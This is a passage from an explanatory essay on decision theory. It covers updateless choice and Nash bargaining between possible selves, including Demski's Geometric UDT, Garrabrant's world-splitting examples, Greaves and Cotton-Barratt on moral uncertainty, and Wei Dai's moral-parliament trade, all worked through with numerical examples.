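Demski argues that someone can care about a world that doesn't exist, because one world can contain facts about another. For example, someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and a person who values rainbows wherever they occur might care about the simulated rainbows. Some people may even care about purely mathematical patterns, such as those in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that changes by simple rules), whether or not anybody runs it. Demski calls values that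 concern other worlds "nosy neighbors" and is reluctant to rule them out because human values may well be like this.

People can also have a practical reason to care about other worlds. Suppose the predictor Omega works out what the machine would do in the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies in the puppy world accordingly. Then even people who want puppies only in their own world have a reason to care what the machine would do in the rainbow world.

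### Whether one possible self cares about another

For most buyers, the self who dislikes opera probably doesn't care whether the other self gets to go. A person who finds opera boring gets little comfort from knowing that they would have had a lovely winter if their taste had been different. Each self wants its own evenings to be pleasant, so a buyer who can wait for the rehearsal should plan to go to the opera if they like it and do something else if they don't.

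Convictions are more likely to extend to cases in which you would have believed something else. Suppose you are planning a bequest and are unsure whether opera is a great art that deserves support or a luxury whose funding should go to hospitals. If you become convinced that opera matters, you may want the money to support it even in the case where you would have come to prefer hospitals. If you would feel just as strongly about funding hospitals in the reverse case, the plan with the highest average value may be to fund whichever cause does more with the money by its own standard, whatever you later come to believe.

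In the conditional gift, each self may care only about their own evenings, but the friend's prediction connects them, as Omega connects the two worlds. Suppose the disappointed buyer gives the other self's gain a weight of t relative to their own loss, and still uses the odds from before the rehearsal. Paying is then worthwhile if 0.4 × 100t is greater than 0.6 × 15, which requires t to be above 0.225.

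If a buyer cared equally about both possible selves before the rehearsal but has t = 0 after it, their aims have changed along with their beliefs, so the argument for paying does not apply to them. They may regret that their earlier self could not bind them, but they aren't misunderstanding their own interests.

### Bargaining between possible selves

One way to stop a plan from sacrificing a possible self is to look for a plan that all of them could agree to. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargaining between people. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they can't agree. If dᵢ is party i's utility at that point and uᵢ(a) is their utility from option a, the solution is the option that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement and maximizes

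Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ,

the product of everyone's gains, each raised to the power of that party's weight pᵢ. Nash gave the parties equal weights.

Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's theory to bargainers who lack information about each other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the weighted Nash formula to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargaining parties, and each is weighted by the person's probability that it is true.

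This formula doesn't require a common scale. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the same option wins. Adding a constant to one party's utilities changes nothing, because the constant cancels when you subtract the disagreement point. Nash bargaining therefore avoids Ngo's problem of adding up different agents' utilities.

The Nash bargaining solution requires a disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement, and this can greatly affect the result. Suppose two parties with equal weights are dividing 100 and value money in proportion to its amount. If both get nothing without an agreement, they take 50 each. If the first would get 40 anyway and the second nothing, the solution maximizes (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is the first party's share, so the first takes 70 and the second 30.

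When people bargain, there is often a fact about what would happen if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious equivalent for theories inside one person's head, and the same is true of possible selves. The candidates they suggest include the worst result for each party, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each party's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that party's weight.

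### Wishes that span worlds and wishes that do not

In 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant used Nash bargaining to show that it matters whether a person's wishes extend across worlds. He imagined a person with one part that wants to save the world, weighted two thirds, and another that wants to play video games, weighted one third. If the person followed the larger part, they would never play. If the two parts bargain over the person's time, with each part's worst result as the disagreement point, the share s spent on saving the world maximizes s^(2/3) × (1 − s)^(1/3), which gives s = 2/3.

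Now suppose the person could be in any of five worlds, and that an hour of work does i times as much good in world i as in world 1. Let sᵢ be the share of time they spend working in world i. If each part of the person treats all five worlds as one pool, the bargain maximizes

(s₁ + 2s₂ + 3s₃ + 4s₄ + 5s₅)^(2/3) × (5 − s₁ − s₂ − s₃ − s₄ − s₅)^(1/3).

The solution is to play all day in worlds 1 and 2 and work all day in worlds 3, 4 and 5. This is efficient because the work happens where it does the most good. But a person in world 5 never gets to play, and their only compensation is that they would have played all day if they had been in world 1 or 2.

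Garrabrant thinks it is a mistake to treat the wish to play as a single wish. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about every possible world, but someone who wants to play a game wants to play it in the world they are actually in. He therefore splits the wish to play into five parties, each with a weight of 1/15 and an interest in only one world, and keeps the wish to save the world as a single party with a weight of 2/3.

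Let S = s₁ + 2s₂ + 3s₃ + 4s₄ + 5s₅ be the total good done. At the best bargain, moving a little time from play to work in world i must leave the product unchanged, so

(2/3) × i/S = (1/15) × 1/(1 − sᵢ), which means 1 − sᵢ = S/(10i).

Substituting these shares into the formula for S gives S = 15 − S/2, so S = 10. The share of time spent working in world i is then 1 − 1/i.

| World | Share spent working, with one wish to play across all worlds | Share spent working, with a separate wish to play in each world |
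|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 |

The total good falls from 12 to 10, but the person gets some time to play in every world. In world 1 they do no work, but the part of them that wants to save the world doesn't lose out, because it cares about all five worlds and gets more time in the others.

The moderate shares depend on the worlds being fairly similar. If an hour of work did ten times as much good in each world as in the one before, the same method would assign no work in worlds 1 to 3, about 8 percent in world 4 and 91 percent in world 5. The bargain also assumes the person would have kept to it in every world. Someone in world 5 who suspects they would have played all day in world 4 anyway has less reason to work so hard.

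Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out another odd result. When utilities are proportional to time or money, dividing the time or money is exactly as good under Nash bargaining as tossing a weighted coin for all of it. The person in world 5 could therefore spend four fifths of their time working, or take a four in five chance of working all the time and a one in five chance of playing all the time. Most people who want a balanced life wouldn't consider these equally good.

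Bargaining across possibilities can also make a choice depend on something that didn't happen. In another of Garrabrant's examples, Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of getting a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city. Because he would do so well in that likelier case, they agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. If the job falls through, Bob gets his last choice under a deal that would have benefited him mainly if he had got the job. Garrabrant considers this fair, and it may be, since Bob agreed to it, but it would be harder to justify to Bob if they had never discussed it.

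### Bargaining from what an updating agent would do

*Geometric UDT* combines bargaining with updateless choice. The disagreement point is what would happen if the agent simply updated on everything it learned.

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses about what you value.
2. For each hypothesis, work out how well an updating agent would do by those values.
3. Among the policies that do at least as well under every hypothesis, choose the one with the largest product of gains. Demski also suggests weighting each gain by the hypothesis's probability.

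In the puppies and rainbows example, an updating machine makes whatever people value, which is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. When people care about both worlds, always making rainbows would be worth 200 to those who value rainbows and nothing to those who value puppies, so the rule excludes it. Any other change also helps one group only by hurting the other. A machine that follows the rule therefore does no better than an updating one, but people who value puppies still get puppies.

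The lollipop case shows how bargaining can improve on updating. Suppose a person is unsure whether they want paperclips or lollipops, and whichever they want is the harder one to make in their world. They would value it equally in both worlds. If they update, they make one of the thing they want. If they instead plan to make the easier thing in each world, each possible self gets ten of what it wants from the other's world, nine more than from updating. Demski's rule chooses this plan because both selves prefer it.

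No other policy would be better for one hypothesis without being worse for another, so the chosen policy also maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities. Demski calls these probabilities the fair prior, and calls the agent's actual beliefs the honest prior. For puppies and rainbows, the honest prior is 50 percent each, while the fair prior for rainbows is 90/190, or about 47 percent. Under the fair prior, always making rainbows, always making puppies and making what people value all have the same expected utility. This small change in the weights is enough to remove the case for ignoring what people want, but bargaining is still needed to choose among the tied policies.

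Suppose the opera buyer's two tastes count as separate parties. In the bad bargain and the conditional gift, an updating buyer gets no offer, so both selves start from zero. Paying would leave the disappointed self 20 or 15 worse off, so under the rule the buyer refuses. In the late bill, the buyer already knows their taste, and paying leaves their only self 60 ahead, so they pay. Gauthier's 1994 test gives the same answers.

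Demski noticed this limitation a year earlier in *In defense of open-minded UDT*. When Omega asks for $100, the self who pays gets nothing in return, so bargaining gives that self no reason to agree. Demski imagined that this self might still agree to pay sometimes as part of a larger bargain. The variant of the conditional gift in which the friend asks for 15 whatever the buyer's taste is a simple bargain of this kind, because both selves gain.

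The bargain's starting point matters here too. An ordinary ticket at 40 also leaves a disappointed buyer 20 worse off, yet the rule would allow the purchase. An updating buyer who has to decide today would buy the ticket, because it is worth 52 to them on average. The bargain therefore starts from buying, and the self who would love opera can refuse to give up the ticket.

The division into parties matters just as much. A buyer could say that they have only one value, enjoying their evenings, and that whether they like opera is a fact about what they enjoy. Then there is only one party, and the rule becomes ordinary updateless choice, which tells them to pay in the conditional gift. Demski hopes that weighting by probability will make the result depend less on how the prior is divided, but the weights can't help here because a party who would lose can block the plan however small its weight.

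### Objections to the bargain

One reader of *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was the right answer. The reader argued that if people care equally about both worlds whichever values they have, it doesn't matter which world they are in, so they may as well make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski replied that this would be true if an even split between puppies and rainbows best described what people want. But if people have definite values that they don't yet know, the machine can discover them, and ignoring them would be an avoidable disaster if people turn out to value puppies.

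The reader answered that the example already assumes that people don't know their values and that those values, whatever they are, apply to both worlds. Demski partly conceded this but still wanted a guarantee about people's true values, not just a good average over their guesses. The guarantee holds, but it only ensures that people do at least as well as they would with an updating machine. Compared with always making rainbows, people who want puppies gain 90 and people who want rainbows lose 100. Someone who accepts the assumptions and trusts the common scale therefore has a good case for rainbows, but anyone who doubts that the 90 and the 100 can be compared has more reason to bargain.

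Another reader suggested that the machine should aim only to do what the people it observes want, where they are, rather than try to serve those values in every possible world. This would return the example to the first column of the table, where there is nothing to bargain about. The aim is right if people's values are local, but otherwise it ignores part of what they care about.

Directly opposed values cause a more technical problem. In the lollipop case, the plan to make the easy thing gives a product of 9 × 9 = 81. If we add two hypotheses, one on which you want as much noise as possible and one on which you want as little as possible, the product becomes zero, because the plan doesn't affect noise and the gain under each new hypothesis is zero. The rule then ranks a plan that gives two possible selves ten times as much no higher than one that gives them nothing extra. No plan can fix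 this, because any gain under one noise hypothesis is a loss under the other.

Leaving out the opposed pair would solve this case without making anyone worse off. That wouldn't help if every possible set of values had an exact opposite, which Demski thinks will be common with machine learning methods. Demski suggests finding instead a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, broad enough that it very probably includes what people actually value. Someone would then have to decide which values to leave out, and the guarantee would be lost if those included the true ones.

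Two losses multiply to give a positive number, so a plan in which two parties each lose 10 has a product of 100 and beats a plan in which they each gain 9, which has a product of 81. To prevent this, the rule must explicitly require that nobody does worse than under updating.

### Deals that nobody made

The result of a bargain can also depend on how many decisions it covers. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny is equally unsure between two moral theories and faces two decisions: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The first theory gives most weight to where the money goes, and the second to not killing. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each, and each theory scores 0 on average. If they bargain over both together, she lets two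 die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, and each theory scores 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one way of averaging the theories' scores, partly because nobody can bargain over every decision in their life at once.

An updateless bargainer would have to commit to pay before knowing what a good is worth to them, and would sometimes have to honour trades they never considered. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Wei Dai (2014) gives the example of Tom, who wants as much happiness as possible in the far future, and Eve, who cares about herself and the near term. They think it equally likely that the universe can support a limited amount of computation or a vastly larger amount. They agree that Tom will give Eve his $1 million if the universe is limited, and that Eve will give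 Tom $100,000 if it is vast. Tom accepts these terms because money could do much more good in a vast universe.

Wei Dai then considers a person who is torn between Tom's values and Eve's. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Before anyone knew how large the universe was, Tom's delegates would have traded their votes in a limited universe for more votes in a vast one. Scientists' best guess is now that the universe is limited, so Dai asks whether the person should stop caring much about the far future.

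Wei Dai found this conclusion counterintuitive and became more sceptical of the parliament. But forbidding trades may lead the person to choose an option that is worse than an alternative under some of their theories and better under none. One reader added that if the parliament settles everything at the start, it must also plan for the person changing their mind about ethics.

Tom owes Eve the money because they made a deal, but the undecided person made no deal, and their parliament never met. That person is closer to the owner of Dworkin's painting, who would have sold it on Monday but was never asked. They may still decide to act as if the delegates had traded, if they care about what would have happened in a vast universe as much as about what happens in this one. Otherwise, the trade gives them nothing in return for the votes.
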